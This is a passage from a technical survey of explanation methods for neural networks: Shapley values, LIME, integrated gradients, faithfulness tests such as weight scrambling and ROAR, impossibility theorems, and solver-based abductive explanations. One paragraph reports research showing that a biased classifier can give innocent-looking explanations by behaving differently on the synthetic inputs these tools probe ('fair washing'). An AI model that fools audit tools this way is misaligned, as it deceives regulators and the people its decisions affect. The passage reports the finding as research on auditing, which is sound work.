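A unit with a hard threshold has no useful slope, so the gradient methods need a smoothed version, with output 1/(1 + e<sup>−(2a + 2b + 2c − 3)</sup>). For this applicant the output is about 0.73. The slope is 2 × 0.73 × 0.27 ≈ 0.39 for each of a, b and c, because all three have the same weight. Integrated gradients with a baseline of no warning signs give about 0.34 to a, 0.34 to b and 0 to c, since c does not change between the baseline and the applicant.

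Calculating Shapley values requires the output for every set of known signs. A known sign is fixed at the applicant's own value, which is 0 for c. The table gives the output with absent signs set to 0, and also the average output over all possible values of the absent signs, each equally likely.

| Known signs | Output, absent signs set to 0 | Output, absent signs averaged |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1/2 |
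| a | 0 | 3/4 |
| b | 0 | 3/4 |
| c | 0 | 1/4 |
| a and b | 1 | 1 |
| a and c | 0 | 1/2 |
| b and c | 0 | 1/2 |
| a, b and c | 1 | 1 |

A sign comes first in 1/3 of the possible orders, last in 1/3, and directly after each one of the other two in 1/6. With absent signs set to 0, the sums are:

- a: 1/3 × (0 − 0) + 1/6 × (1 − 0) + 1/6 × (0 − 0) + 1/3 × (1 − 0) = 1/2
- b: 1/2, by the same sum with a and b exchanged
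- c: 1/3 × (0 − 0) + 1/6 × (0 − 0) + 1/6 × (0 − 0) + 1/3 × (1 − 1) = 0

With absent signs averaged, they are:

- a: 1/3 × (3/4 − 1/2) + 1/6 × (1 − 3/4) + 1/6 × (1/2 − 1/4) + 1/3 × (1 − 1/2) = 1/3
- b: 1/3, again by exchanging a and b
- c: 1/3 × (1/4 − 1/2) + 1/6 × (1/2 − 3/4) + 1/6 × (1/2 − 3/4) + 1/3 × (1 − 1) = −1/6

Both sets of scores are complete. The first adds up to 1 from a starting value of 0, and the second adds up to 1/2 from a starting value of 1/2.

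LIME as Ribeiro and colleagues describe it only switches off parts that are present, so it never tests c = 1 and cannot give c any weight. If it samples the four combinations of a and b equally often, weights them equally and allows a constant term, the best fit gives a and b scores of 1/2 each, with a constant of −1/4. For the applicant this predicts 3/4 instead of 1, which violates local accuracy. If each sign switched off multiplies an example's weight by 0.37, the scores for a and b rise to 0.73. The nearest counterfactuals, neither of which involves c, are that the unit would have approved the loan without the missed payment or without the heavy debts.

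The long-held job is as important as the other two features according to the gradient, irrelevant according to one set of Shapley values, and a point in the applicant's favour according to the other. All three results are correct. The gradient measures what would happen if c began to rise, and a new job would push the sum further past the threshold. The score of 0 comes from comparing the applicant with someone who has no warning signs, since c = 0 for both. When the comparison is instead with someone whose signs are unknown, the score is −1/6, because learning that c = 0 makes a refusal less likely on average, although it made no difference to this applicant once a and b were known. A lender that reported only "employment: −1/6" would leave out the comparison needed to interpret the score.

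None of these explanations describes the unit's steps. The equal gradients reflect the equal weights but leave out the comparison with the threshold. The Shapley values, LIME scores and counterfactuals would be the same for the three-unit network that checks pairs of signs.

### Use on larger models in 2025 and 2026

The survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues found that these methods remain in common use, but they are awkward to apply to large language models, which make a separate prediction for each word they write. Explaining a 500-word answer to a 1,000-word prompt would require half a million scores for the prompt alone. Integrated gradients with 50 steps would take 25,000 passes through the model, and exact Shapley values would involve 2<sup>1000</sup> combinations of prompt words for every word of the answer. Scores for single words may also explain little about an answer that depends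 on how the words combine. Researchers who study language models therefore often test what information a layer contains, or trace which internal components affect an answer.

For image networks, researchers still build on the older methods. Rodrigues, Boutry and Najman, in *Explaining with trees*, say that integrated gradients produce noisy maps and that LIME may not reflect a model's internal logic. Their system, xAiTrees, uses the model itself to divide an image into nested regions, and can combine these with existing methods to give explanations at several scales. They report that its explanations are more faithful than those of traditional methods, though this depends on how researchers test faithfulness.

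## Tests of whether input scores are faithful, from 2018

Researchers seldom know the correct explanation of a large network's output, so they can seldom test an explanation by comparing it with the correct one. Many people therefore judged saliency maps by eye, and trusted a map that highlighted the dog in a photograph of a dog. From 2018, researchers developed tests that do not require the correct explanation. Each test checks for something a faithful explanation should do, such as change when the network changes.

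### Scrambling the weights

An edge detector is a simple program that marks sharp changes of brightness in a picture, using no network and no training data. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues found that its output looked strikingly like some saliency maps. An edge detector will outline the bird in a photograph of a bird, so a saliency map can look right without depending on the network.

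Their first test replaced a network's trained weights with random numbers. This destroys what the network learned, so a map that explains what it learned should change. They randomised the layers one after another, starting nearest the output, and compared the map at each stage with the original. In a second test, they shuffled the labels on the training images and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. Such a network can only guess on new images, so its maps should differ from those of a network trained on the true labels.

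They ran the tests on a large network for ImageNet and on small networks for pictures of handwritten digits and clothes. Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed, because their maps changed. Guided backpropagation failed, because its maps hardly changed even when every weight was random. This variant of the gradient method sets negative slopes to zero as it works back through each ReLU, which makes the maps cleaner. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a guided backpropagation map, failed too.

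With integrated gradients, scrambling the top layers was enough to randomise the signs of the scores, but their sizes still traced the outline of the bird. Black pixels score 0 against a black baseline whatever the weights are, so a white digit on a black background keeps its shape even if the slopes are random, and someone who looked only at the picture could mistake it for a real explanation.

The same thing can happen with the lender. Suppose a program is meant to explain each refusal by listing the warning signs on the application. For the applicant with a missed payment and heavy debts, the list is correct. But the program would give the same list if the two-of-three unit had random weights, because the list describes the application, not the unit.

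Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, objected that the choice of task can make a sound method fail the test. A picture of a handwritten digit contains nothing but the digit, so a trained network should use the digit and a random network may respond to it too. The maps for the two networks can then match even if the method is working properly.

Researchers designed tasks for which the maps ought to differ. In one, they added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to each picture of a digit. One network learned to name the digit and another learned to identify the added shape, if any, both with 99% accuracy. In another task, they placed two small photographs side by side, such as one of an espresso and one of a baboon, and trained a network to name the object that belonged to a particular group. Guided backpropagation highlighted the relevant object in both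 tasks, and its maps looked different from those for a random network.

Yona and Greenfeld support this mainly with example maps, without the similarity scores that Adebayo and colleagues calculated. Their result shows that a failure on one task is not enough to rule out a method everywhere, but it does not make guided backpropagation safe for ordinary photographs, where its maps may look the same whether or not the network has learned anything. They concluded that the check, when done carefully, may be too weak to separate good methods from bad ones. A method can pass merely because its maps depend on the weights, even in the wrong way.

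### Removing pixels and training again

Another approach is to remove the pixels with the highest scores and see how much the network's accuracy falls. But a picture full of blanks is unlike anything the network saw in training, which can itself lower accuracy. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues measured this effect in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018). Their network labelled 76.7% of ImageNet pictures correctly. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each picture with the average colour, its accuracy fell to 0.5%. A new network trained on pictures altered in the same way reached 63.5%, so most of the fall had come from the unfamiliar look of the pictures rather than the loss of information.

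They therefore proposed ROAR, short for "remove and retrain":

1. Use the method under test to score every pixel in every training and test picture.
2. Replace the highest-scoring pixels with the average colour, at several levels from 10% to 90%.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the damaged pictures, and repeat this five times.
4. Measure the average accuracy on the damaged test pictures. The lower it is, the more useful information the method found.

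A good method should at least do better than removing pixels at random or removing the edges. The table gives the accuracy on three sets of photographs after the removal of 90% of the pixels:

| Basis for choosing pixels | ImageNet | Birds | Food |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pixels removed | 76.7% | 66.7% | 84.5% |
| Random choice | 63.5% | 38.1% | 68.4% |
| Edge detector | 65.9% | 44.3% | 69.6% |
| Gradient | 66.8% | 56.1% | 78.4% |
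| Integrated gradients | 68.2% | 60.3% | 80.9% |
| Guided backpropagation | 70.4% | 59.8% | 75.7% |
| VarGrad | 10.4% | 9.2% | 15.7% |

The three standard methods did worse than chance on all three sets. VarGrad did far better. It adds random noise to a picture 15 times, calculates the gradient each time, and scores each pixel by how much its gradient varies. Averaging the 15 gradients instead, as SmoothGrad does, did not help. Hooker and colleagues could not explain VarGrad's success, but they noticed that it tended to remove whole objects, while the weaker methods removed pixels scattered across the picture.

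This suggests that VarGrad may have done well because its maps are smooth rather than because they are faithful. A network can probably infer a missing pixel from its neighbours, but not a missing region, so ROAR may reward any method that produces smooth maps. Later work supports this. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reports a ROAR test on small photographs in which integrated gradients again did badly and Grad-CAM, whose maps are smooth, did well. Smoothing the maps from the paper's own method improved its result to about the level of Grad-CAM's. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) describes a persistent "blurriness bias" in ROAR.

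Another limitation of ROAR is that the retrained network is not the one the scores were meant to explain. Suppose that heavy debts and new jobs always go together in a lender's data, and that the lender's network uses only the debts. A correct explanation gives all the credit to debts. But a network retrained without the debts can use the jobs instead and lose no accuracy, which makes the correct explanation look worthless. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy may not fall until all the redundant features are removed, which is why they test several levels of removal. Their results are good evidence of where the information in a picture lies, but weaker evidence of how a particular network uses it.

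### Innocent explanations and attention weights

These tests assume that nobody is trying to deceive the person who reads the scores. In 2020 Dylan Slack and colleagues showed that LIME and SHAP can produce innocent-looking explanations for a biased classifier. Many of the made-up examples behind these scores do not resemble real cases, so a model that used race for real applicants and something harmless for made-up ones could look fair. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) cites the finding as evidence that these methods are open to "fair washing", or making an unfair model appear fair. This risk matters most when a company explains its own model to a regulator, because the company controls the model and may have a motive to hide a bias.

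Some researchers hoped to use a language network's attention weights as input scores, which would avoid the need for a separate scoring method. The network calculates these weights as it runs, and they control how much each word contributes to the next layer. In 2019 Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace argued that attention weights are not an explanation, partly because very different weights could lead to the same output. Sarah Wiegreffe and Yuval Pinter replied that year that whether the weights count as an explanation depends on what an explanation has to do.

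Whether attention weights are faithful depends partly on which of the two kinds of faithfulness is meant. If other attention weights would give the same output, the actual weights are a poor guide to what the output depends on. The model still used them to compute the output, so they may belong in an account of that process, though only as a small part. Moshkovitz and colleagues partly blame such disputes on the lack of a single agreed test of faithfulness.

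### When methods disagree

Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies to find out how often practitioners run into conflicting explanations. Of the 25, 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One had seen a bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another. Almost all thought the sizes of scores from different methods were not comparable, and instead compared which features came top, in what order, and with what sign.

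The researchers turned these criteria into six measures and applied them to six methods, including LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients. One model predicted the risk scores of criminal defendants from seven features. In 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, the two methods ranked the features in partly opposite orders for several defendants. For a network that sorted news stories by topic, most pairs of methods put fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words in the same position. Some of the other measures overstate agreement. With seven features, for example, any two lists of the top five must have at least three in common.

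Agreement also depended on whether the methods scored patches of a photograph or single pixels. The correlation between LIME's and SHAP's rankings of patches was 0.90, while the correlation between integrated gradients and SmoothGrad on single pixels was 0.001.

In an online study, Krishna and colleagues then showed pairs of explanations to about two dozen researchers, data scientists and engineers, and asked which one they would rely on. Participants judged that the explanations mostly or completely disagreed in 68% of cases. They picked SHAP in two-thirds of the disagreements that involved it. In 86% of responses, people used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing their favourite method, or did not know how to decide.

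Two explanations can disagree without either being false. The lender's applicant got three different scores for a long-held job, all correct, because the methods made different comparisons. Someone who knows what each method compares can choose the one that fits their question, but someone who simply uses a favourite may get the answer to a different question. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training networks so that explanation methods agree more. Users would then not have to choose, but two methods can agree and both be misleading.

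### What complete scores cannot reveal

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved that, for a large class of methods, an input's score does not in general show how changing that input would change the output. People often read scores this way. If income has a positive score, they expect a higher income to raise the output, and if it has a score of 0, they expect a change in income to have no effect. The paper appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2024.

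The theorem covers every method that is both complete and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and the average output for the baseline. It is linear if, whenever the output is a sum of functions of single features, each feature's score depends only on that feature's function.

An example with one feature shows the problem. Three networks rate loan applications from 0 to 1 using only the applicant's income, and the baseline is an income of 0:

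| Income | Network A | Network B | Network C |
|---|---|---|---|
| £0 (baseline) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| £25,000 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| £30,000 (applicant) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| £35,000 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

Completeness requires income to score 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 in all three networks. Yet a pay rise of £5,000 would make no difference in network A, help the applicant in B and harm them in C. The score depends on how the applicant compares with a distant baseline, but the applicant wants to know how a small change in income would affect the result.

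To state the theorem, let F<sub>0</sub> be the set of models in which raising the feature raises the output, and F<sub>1</sub> the set in which raising it lowers the output. A user sees only the scores Φ(f) of a model f and has to decide which set it belongs to. Let h(Φ(f)) be the probability that the user chooses F<sub>1</sub>. The user's guaranteed chances of being right are

Spec = inf<sub>f in F<sub>0</sub></sub> [1 − h(Φ(f))] and Sens = inf<sub>f in F<sub>1</sub></sub> h(Φ(f)),

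where "inf" means the lowest value over all the models in the set. The theorem says that

Spec ≤ 1 − Sens.

Tossing a coin instead of using the scores gives a Spec and a Sens of 1/2, which reaches this limit. The proof works by finding two models, one from each set, that have identical scores, like networks B and C. The user must therefore choose F<sub>1</sub> with the same probability p for both, so Spec is at most 1 − p and Sens is at most p. The same argument applies to other questions about nearby behaviour, such as whether the output responds to a feature at all.

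The theorem holds under two conditions. The models must be flexible enough to behave one way near the input and another way further away, as moderately sized ReLU networks are. The baseline must also lie at least partly outside the range of changes the user cares about.

The theorem is about the worst case, and training may seldom produce networks like B and C, so Bilodeau and colleagues also looked beyond the worst case. They proved that for one family of very simple curves with a randomly chosen coefficient, the sign of the score gives the wrong direction at least a quarter of the time. They also trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, five of tables and three of images. They used scores to predict whether raising a feature would raise the output and whether the output was sensitive to that feature, then checked by changing the feature and running the network again. SHAP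 and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every case. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tables, but every method was close to guessing on images. The image result may matter less in practice, because each feature was a single pixel and few users want to know about one pixel.

Several things escape the theorem. If the model is linear, most methods recover its behaviour correctly. If the change is small enough, the plain gradient always reveals whether the output is sensitive to a feature. And a user can skip the scores and run the model on changed inputs. Suppose that the output never changes by more than L times the change in a feature. If a user tries n random changes of up to δ, the chance of detecting an effect of at least ε is at least

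1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))<sup>n</sup>,

with no false alarms. For L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five runs give a chance of 1 − 0.6<sup>5</sup>, or about 92%. The cost rises steeply when features change together, and Bilodeau and colleagues estimate about 20,000 runs for ten features.

Another possible remedy is to score groups of features. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that one score per feature is inadequate even for some very simple functions with a single group of correlated features, and gives a positive result for group scores. In the lender example, scores of 1/2 for the applicant's missed payment and 1/2 for the debts do not show that the refusal required both, whereas a single score for the pair could.

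### Planting the answer

Bilodeau and colleagues could check their predictions by running a model and seeing how its output responded to a given change. Finding out which part of a photograph a network relies on is harder. Researchers can avoid this problem by building the data so that a network can be accurate only if it uses certain features. Yona and Greenfeld did this with their digits and shapes. The network that identified the added shape had to use that shape, so they knew where a correct map should be bright.

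Hooker and colleagues checked whether removing features without retraining the model is a reliable way to judge a feature ranking, using data where they knew which features mattered. They generated examples with 16 features, only four of which carried information about the label, and ranked the features in the worst possible order, with the 12 useless ones first. When they removed features in this order without retraining, accuracy soon fell, which made the worst ranking look good. With retraining, accuracy held steady until all 12 useless features, 75% of the total, were gone. This is strong evidence that removal without retraining can mislead, at least for the simple linear model they used.

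We can be sure of a planted answer only to the extent that the task forces the network to use it. The network for the espresso and baboon pictures was right about 77% of the time, so it may have used other cues in some of them. Planted features also tend to be simple and separate, and a method that finds a rectangle beside a digit may miss a subtle combination of symptoms in a medical scan. Planted answers can show that a method highlights the wrong object, but they can't show whether a feature should score 1/2 or 1/3, since both scores were correct for the lender's applicant.

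### How the field judges itself in 2026

Researchers now often test faithfulness, but they have not agreed on how to do it. In the review by Moshkovitz and colleagues, 56% of the 617 papers claimed to evaluate it, while only 11% included a study with users. The tests measure different properties, so a method can pass one and fail another. For instance, the plain gradient passed the weight-scrambling test but did worse than random choice in ROAR.

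The older tests remain in use, and researchers sometimes read too much into them. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) introduces an image network whose maps changed greatly when the researchers scrambled its weights. They took this as a sign that the highlighted regions "are indeed what the model sees". The result establishes only the much weaker claim that the maps depend on the weights.

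Practitioners have similar difficulties. Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed 34 of them, and 15 did not know how to check the quality of an explanation. Eighteen had chosen a method partly because it was easy to use and 16 partly because it was popular, but only 10 partly because rigorous research supported it. Even so, 26 found explanations moderately or significantly helpful. This figure may overstate the value of explanations, since people who had found them useful were perhaps more likely to answer the survey, and in earlier research some practitioners were enthusiastic about explanations they misunderstood.

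Moshkovitz and colleagues want researchers to put less effort into new methods, which 77% of the papers proposed, and more into deciding what explanations are for. They argue that explainability has no clear measure of progress, whereas deep learning had the accuracy of its predictions. This is their reply to the objection that deep learning also advanced by trial and error, long before anyone had a theory of it. Cynthia Rudin, one of the group, had already concluded from such failures that important decisions call for models people can read directly.

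They ask researchers to state what an explanation is supposed to achieve, name an experiment that could prove the claim wrong, and test whether the explanation helps people with a particular task. Where possible, they also ask for proof that a method has a stated property under stated assumptions. They do not propose a universal benchmark.

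## Explanations proved by logic, from 2018

Tests such as weight scrambling can expose a bad explanation, but passing them does not prove an explanation correct. From 2018, researchers in automated reasoning instead wrote down in logic what an explanation has to guarantee, then used a program to prove the guarantee for a particular network and input. The network still makes the decision, and the program uses logic afterwards to prove facts about the network's arithmetic.

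Andy Shih, Arthur Choi and Adnan Darwiche published one of the first such methods in 2018, for classifiers that calculate with probabilities. Their explanations were prime implicants, a term from logic for a set of conditions that guarantees a result, where no condition can be removed without losing the guarantee. In 2019 Alexey Ignatiev, Nina Narodytska and Joao Marques-Silva computed explanations of this kind for neural networks and called them abductive explanations. Gallant's MACIE had offered similar guarantees in the 1980s by adding up the weights of the missing readings, but addition is not enough for a network with several layers, because the effect of one input depends on the others.

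### What is enough, and what could change the answer

Suppose a model f gives the output f(v) for an input v. A set X of features is sufficient if fixing those features at their actual values settles the output:

for every input x, if x<sub>i</sub> = v<sub>i</sub> for all i in X, then f(x) = f(v).

An abductive explanation is a sufficient set that would stop being sufficient if it lost any feature. A contrastive explanation is a set Y of features whose change can alter the output while everything else stays the same:

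there is an input x with x<sub>i</sub> = v<sub>i</sub> for all i outside Y, and f(x) ≠ f(v).

It must also be minimal, meaning that no smaller subset of Y has this property. Unlike a counterfactual, a contrastive explanation includes only the features to change, not their new values.

The lender's two-of-three unit refuses the applicant with a missed payment, heavy debts and a long-held job (a = 1, b = 1, c = 0). Fixing a and b keeps the sum at 4 or more, so {a, b} is sufficient. Neither is sufficient alone or with c, so {a, b} is the only abductive explanation. Changing either a or b to 0 lowers the sum to 2 and reverses the decision, so the contrastive explanations are {a} and {b}.

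The two kinds of explanation determine each other. A hitting set of several sets contains at least one member of each, and the abductive explanations are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the contrastive ones. For the applicant, a set that hits both {a} and {b} must contain a and b. If a set X misses some contrastive explanation Y, then changing the features in Y alters the output while everything in X stays fixed, so X is not sufficient. Conversely, if X is not sufficient, some change outside X alters the output, so X misses a contrastive explanation. The contrastive explanations are likewise the minimal hitting sets of the abductive ones. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) traces this relation to Raymond Reiter's work on diagnosing faults in the 1980s.

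A decision can have several abductive explanations. Any two of the three warning signs are enough for a refusal, so for an applicant with all three, {a, b}, {a, c} and {b, c} all qualify. The lender could truthfully send a letter citing any one of these pairs. An applicant who received the first letter and paid off the debts would still be refused, because the missed payment and the new job would remain.

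### Asking a solver

To find an abductive explanation, a program needs to prove statements about every possible input, and there are often infinitely many. *Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification* (Gomes, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) describes how Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva's program translates the network into constraints and passes them to a solver. The solver either finds values that satisfy all the constraints or proves that there are none.

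Weighted sums are already linear equations. A ReLU needs an extra variable z, which must be 0 or 1 and records whether the unit is on. If the unit's sum s always lies between L and U, with L below 0 and U above it, its output y must satisfy

y ≥ 0, y ≥ s, y ≤ Uz and y ≤ s − L(1 − z).

When z = 1, the second and fourth constraints force y to equal s. When z = 0, the first and third force y to be 0. The program then starts with every feature fixed at its actual value and shortens the list:

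1. Free one feature, so that it can take any value in its range.
2. Ask the solver for an input that satisfies the constraints and gives some other class a score at least as high as the predicted class's.
3. If the solver finds one, fix the feature again. If it proves that there is none, leave the feature free.
4. Repeat for each remaining feature. The features still fixed at the end are the explanation.

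For the lender's applicant, freeing a lets the solver set a = 0 and get an approval, so a stays fixed, and so does b. Freeing c gives a sum of 4 or 6, both above 3, so c is dropped. The remaining set of a and b is minimal because a feature that is necessary when more of the others are fixed is still necessary when fewer are.

The order in which the program tries the features can affect the result. For the applicant with all three signs, a program that starts with a frees it and ends with {b, c}, while one that starts with c ends with {a, b}. In a good order, the unimportant features come first, but a user who already knew which those were would have less need of an explanation.

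Each question to the solver can take a long time, so Gomes and colleagues first try a faster check. Their example is a network with two inputs, p between 0 and 0.7 and q between 0.2 and 0.5. Its two hidden units compute ReLU(p + q) and ReLU(p − q), and the scores for the two classes are the sum and the difference of the hidden units' values. For p = 0.7 and q = 0.2, the scores are 1.4 and 0.4, so the network predicts the first class. If q is free, the first hidden unit lies between 0.9 and 1.2 and the second between 0.2 and 0.5. The first score is therefore at least 1.1 and the second at most 1.0, so the prediction stays the same. This proves, without using the solver, that q is unnecessary.

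The check can't settle whether p is necessary. If p is free and q stays at 0.2, the first hidden unit lies between 0.2 and 0.9 and the second between 0 and 0.5. This puts the first score between 0.2 and 1.4 and the second between −0.3 and 0.9. These ranges overlap, so the program has to call the solver. Here p is necessary, because the scores tie whenever p is 0.2 or less. But ranges can also overlap when a feature is unnecessary, because the check treats the hidden units as if they could vary independently.

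### A decisive feature with a SHAP score of zero

Researchers can also compare other explanations with exact definitions. Létoffé and colleagues do this to criticise SHAP, using a model with three features. Features 1 and 2 can be 0 or 1, and feature 3 can be 0, 1 or 2. When feature 1 is 1, the output is always 1. When feature 1 is 0, the output is 4 for one input, 7 for another and 0 for the other four, including both inputs in which feature 3 is 2.

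The input to explain is (1, 1, 2), for which the output is 1. Fixing feature 1 is enough to guarantee this output, and changing feature 1 is the only way to alter it. Features 2 and 3 appear in no abductive or contrastive explanation, so Létoffé and colleagues call them irrelevant. SHAP starts instead from the average output over all inputs that share the known values:

| Known features | Average output | Are they sufficient? |
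|---|---|---|
| None | 17/12 | No |
| 1 | 1 | Yes |
| 2 | 5/3 | No |
| 3 | 1/2 | No |
| 1 and 2 | 1 | Yes |
| 1 and 3 | 1 | Yes |
| 2 and 3 | 1/2 | No |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 1 | Yes |

With the same shares of orders as in the lender's example, the scores are:

- Feature 1: 1/3 × (1 − 17/12) + 1/6 × (1 − 5/3) + 1/6 × (1 − 1/2) + 1/3 × (1 − 1/2) = 0
- Feature 2: 1/3 × (5/3 − 17/12) + 1/6 × (1 − 1) + 1/6 × (1/2 − 1/2) + 1/3 × (1 − 1) = 1/12
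- Feature 3: 1/3 × (1/2 − 17/12) + 1/6 × (1 − 1) + 1/6 × (1/2 − 5/3) + 1/3 × (1 − 1) = −1/2

Létoffé and colleagues propose keeping Shapley's formula but replacing the average output with a value of 1 for a sufficient set and 0 for any other. This gives corrected scores that are 0 for exactly the irrelevant features:

| Feature | Relevant? | SHAP score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 0 | 1 |
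| 2 | No | 0.083 | 0 |
| 3 | No | −0.5 | 0 |

A defender of SHAP could reply that its scores measure something other than relevance. They divide the difference between the average output, 17/12, and the actual output, 1, among the features. Learning that feature 3 is 2 lowers the average from 17/12 to 1/2. Learning that feature 1 is 1 lowers the average if nothing else is known but raises it if feature 3 is known, and in this model the two effects cancel out, so feature 1 scores 0. Létoffé and colleagues call scores misleading whenever they disagree with relevance, so SHAP is bound to fail by that standard wherever the two measures differ. Their criticism is much stronger against the way people use the scores, because anyone who takes a score of 0 to mean "no effect" would be wrong about feature 1, the only feature that can change this output.

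The example also depends on treating the outputs as quantities. If 0, 1, 4 and 7 are just names of classes, their average is meaningless. A user could instead count the output as 1 if it belongs to the class in question and 0 otherwise. SHAP then scores the features 1/2, 0 and 0, which agrees with the logic. But this does not solve the problem in general. The lender's unit already outputs 1 for a refusal and 0 for an approval, and one version of SHAP still gave the long-held job a score of −1/6, although it appears in no abductive explanation. The corrected scores for that applicant are 1/2 for a, 1/2 for b and 0 for c.

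Corrected scores are never negative, because fixing more features cannot make a sufficient set insufficient. They therefore cannot show that a feature counted against the output.

Létoffé and colleagues built their model to make a point, and later gave a continuous function with the same fault. To find out how much the choice of score matters in practice, they compared the top five features under SHAP and under the corrected scores for 11 combinations of model and dataset. On a scale from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (identical rankings), the average agreement ranged from 0 for a network that classifies handwritten digits to 0.84 for a decision tree that classifies irises. They conclude that there is "essentially no correlation", which is too strong for the two decision trees they tested but fair for most of the other models. The comparison shows that the choice of definition matters, but it doesn't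 show which definition is better. For complex models, their program also checks sufficiency only on a sample of inputs, so its results hold for that sample but not necessarily for every input.

### The size of network a solver can handle

*Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) summarises what theorists have proved about how hard the task is. Finding the smallest sufficient set is NP-hard even for a decision tree, so every known method can take exponentially longer as the tree grows. It is harder still for neural networks, because a program has to search through sets of features and check each one against all possible inputs. The deletion method avoids part of this work by finding a sufficient set with no unnecessary features, which may not be the smallest. A program can find such a set quickly for a decision tree, but for a neural network each question to the solver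 can take exponential time.

In practice, this has kept the networks small. Gomes and colleagues tested 20 images of handwritten digits on a network with six layers of eight units. The original method took 9,171 seconds, or nearly eight minutes per image. Their interval check reduced this to 2,513 seconds, or about two minutes each. On some simpler networks, the check made the method slower because the extra checks took longer than the solver calls they replaced. *Slice and Explain* (Queiroz, Cavalcante and Rocha, 2026) splits the range of a feature into parts and simplifies the network separately for each part. This saved more than 40% of the time for some deeper networks but tended to slow down small ones.

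Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026), in *FAME*, speed up the search by freeing many features at once. It would be a mistake to test the features separately and then free all those that pass. For the applicant with all three signs, a program can free a or b without changing the refusal, but freeing both allows an approval. FAME therefore calculates an upper limit on their combined effect. For each rival class i, it finds a starting value b<sub>i</sub>, which is negative if the predicted class is safely ahead, and a cost c<sub>ij</sub>, the most that freeing feature j could add to the rival's position. It can free a whole set A if

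b<sub>i</sub> + Σ<sub>j in A</sub> c<sub>ij</sub> ≤ 0 for every rival class i.

The program adds features to A one at a time, always choosing the feature that uses up the smallest share of the margin over the rival it helps most. It then recalculates the limits with those features free and looks for more to add.

Boumazouza and colleagues compared FAME with VERIX+, the best earlier method, on small networks for handwritten digits and for ten kinds of traffic sign. The fully connected digit network has just 30 units after its 784 input pixels. The table gives the average number of features in an explanation and the average time to find it:

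| Network | VERIX+ | FAME | FAME, then VERIX+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, fully connected | 280 in 13.9 s | 225 in 8.8 s | 224 in 13.7 s |
| Digits, convolutional | 160 in 56.7 s | 122 in 5.6 s | 114 in 33.8 s |
| Signs, fully connected | 313 in 56.2 s | 333 in 5.3 s | 333 in 9.3 s |
| Signs, convolutional | 338 in 185.0 s | 322 in 7.4 s | 322 in 138.1 s |

FAME was faster on all four networks and gave shorter explanations on three. Because its limits are conservative, FAME alone may keep unnecessary features, which a final run of VERIX+ removes.

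The largest network in the study, ResNet-2B, has five convolutional layers and labels small colour photographs. Exact methods ran out of time or memory on it. FAME took about 32 minutes per photograph on a powerful graphics processor. Boumazouza and colleagues report that FAME left an average of 476 of the 1,024 pixels out of the explanation after the main stage, but give 241 for the complete procedure, so the average explanation contained between about 550 and 780 pixels.

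These guarantees are also much weaker than the original definition requires. In the digit experiments, a free pixel could change by at most 0.05, and the limit was lower in the other experiments. An explanation for a picture of a 7 therefore proves only that the network will still classify it as a 7 if the listed pixels stay the same and the others change very slightly. It does not cover pictures in which the other pixels show something else.

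### Explanations too long to read

An explanation that lists 225 of a digit's 784 pixels is hard to follow, even with a proof. In *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks*, Soria, Chihani and colleagues (2025) argue that pixels are the wrong unit for a human reader. They apply the same logic to prototype networks, which classify a picture by comparing patches of it with prototypes, or typical patches from training images. The usual explanation for such a network's answer is the set of prototypes that matched best.

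Their example is a network with five prototypes that tells emperor penguins from royal penguins. Each class score is a weighted sum of how strongly the prototypes match:

| Prototype | Match in the first picture | Match in the second picture | Weight for emperor | Weight for royal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emperor beak | 1 | 6 | 10 | 0 |
| Emperor neck patch | 3 | 7 | 10 | 0 |
| Black back, white belly | 1 | 1 | 7 | 5 |
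| Royal beak | 8 | 8 | 0 | 10 |
| Royal crest | 2 | 2 | 0 | 15 |

The first picture scores 47 for emperor and 115 for royal, so the network classifies it as "royal" and outputs the royal beak as the reason. The royal beak is also the best match in the second picture, and the match is equally strong, but that picture scores 137 for emperor and 115 for royal, so the network classifies it as "emperor". The royal beak is therefore not a sufficient reason for the classification "royal".

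To get a guarantee, Soria and colleagues add prototypes in order of strength until the rest could not change the answer, whatever their values. In the first picture, the next prototype is the emperor neck patch, with a match of 3, so the remaining matches can be at most 3. Even if they favour the emperor as much as possible, it still scores 14 points less than the royal penguin. The explanation therefore needs two prototypes. The second is evidence against the answer, but it is included because its weak match limits how strong the remaining ones can be.

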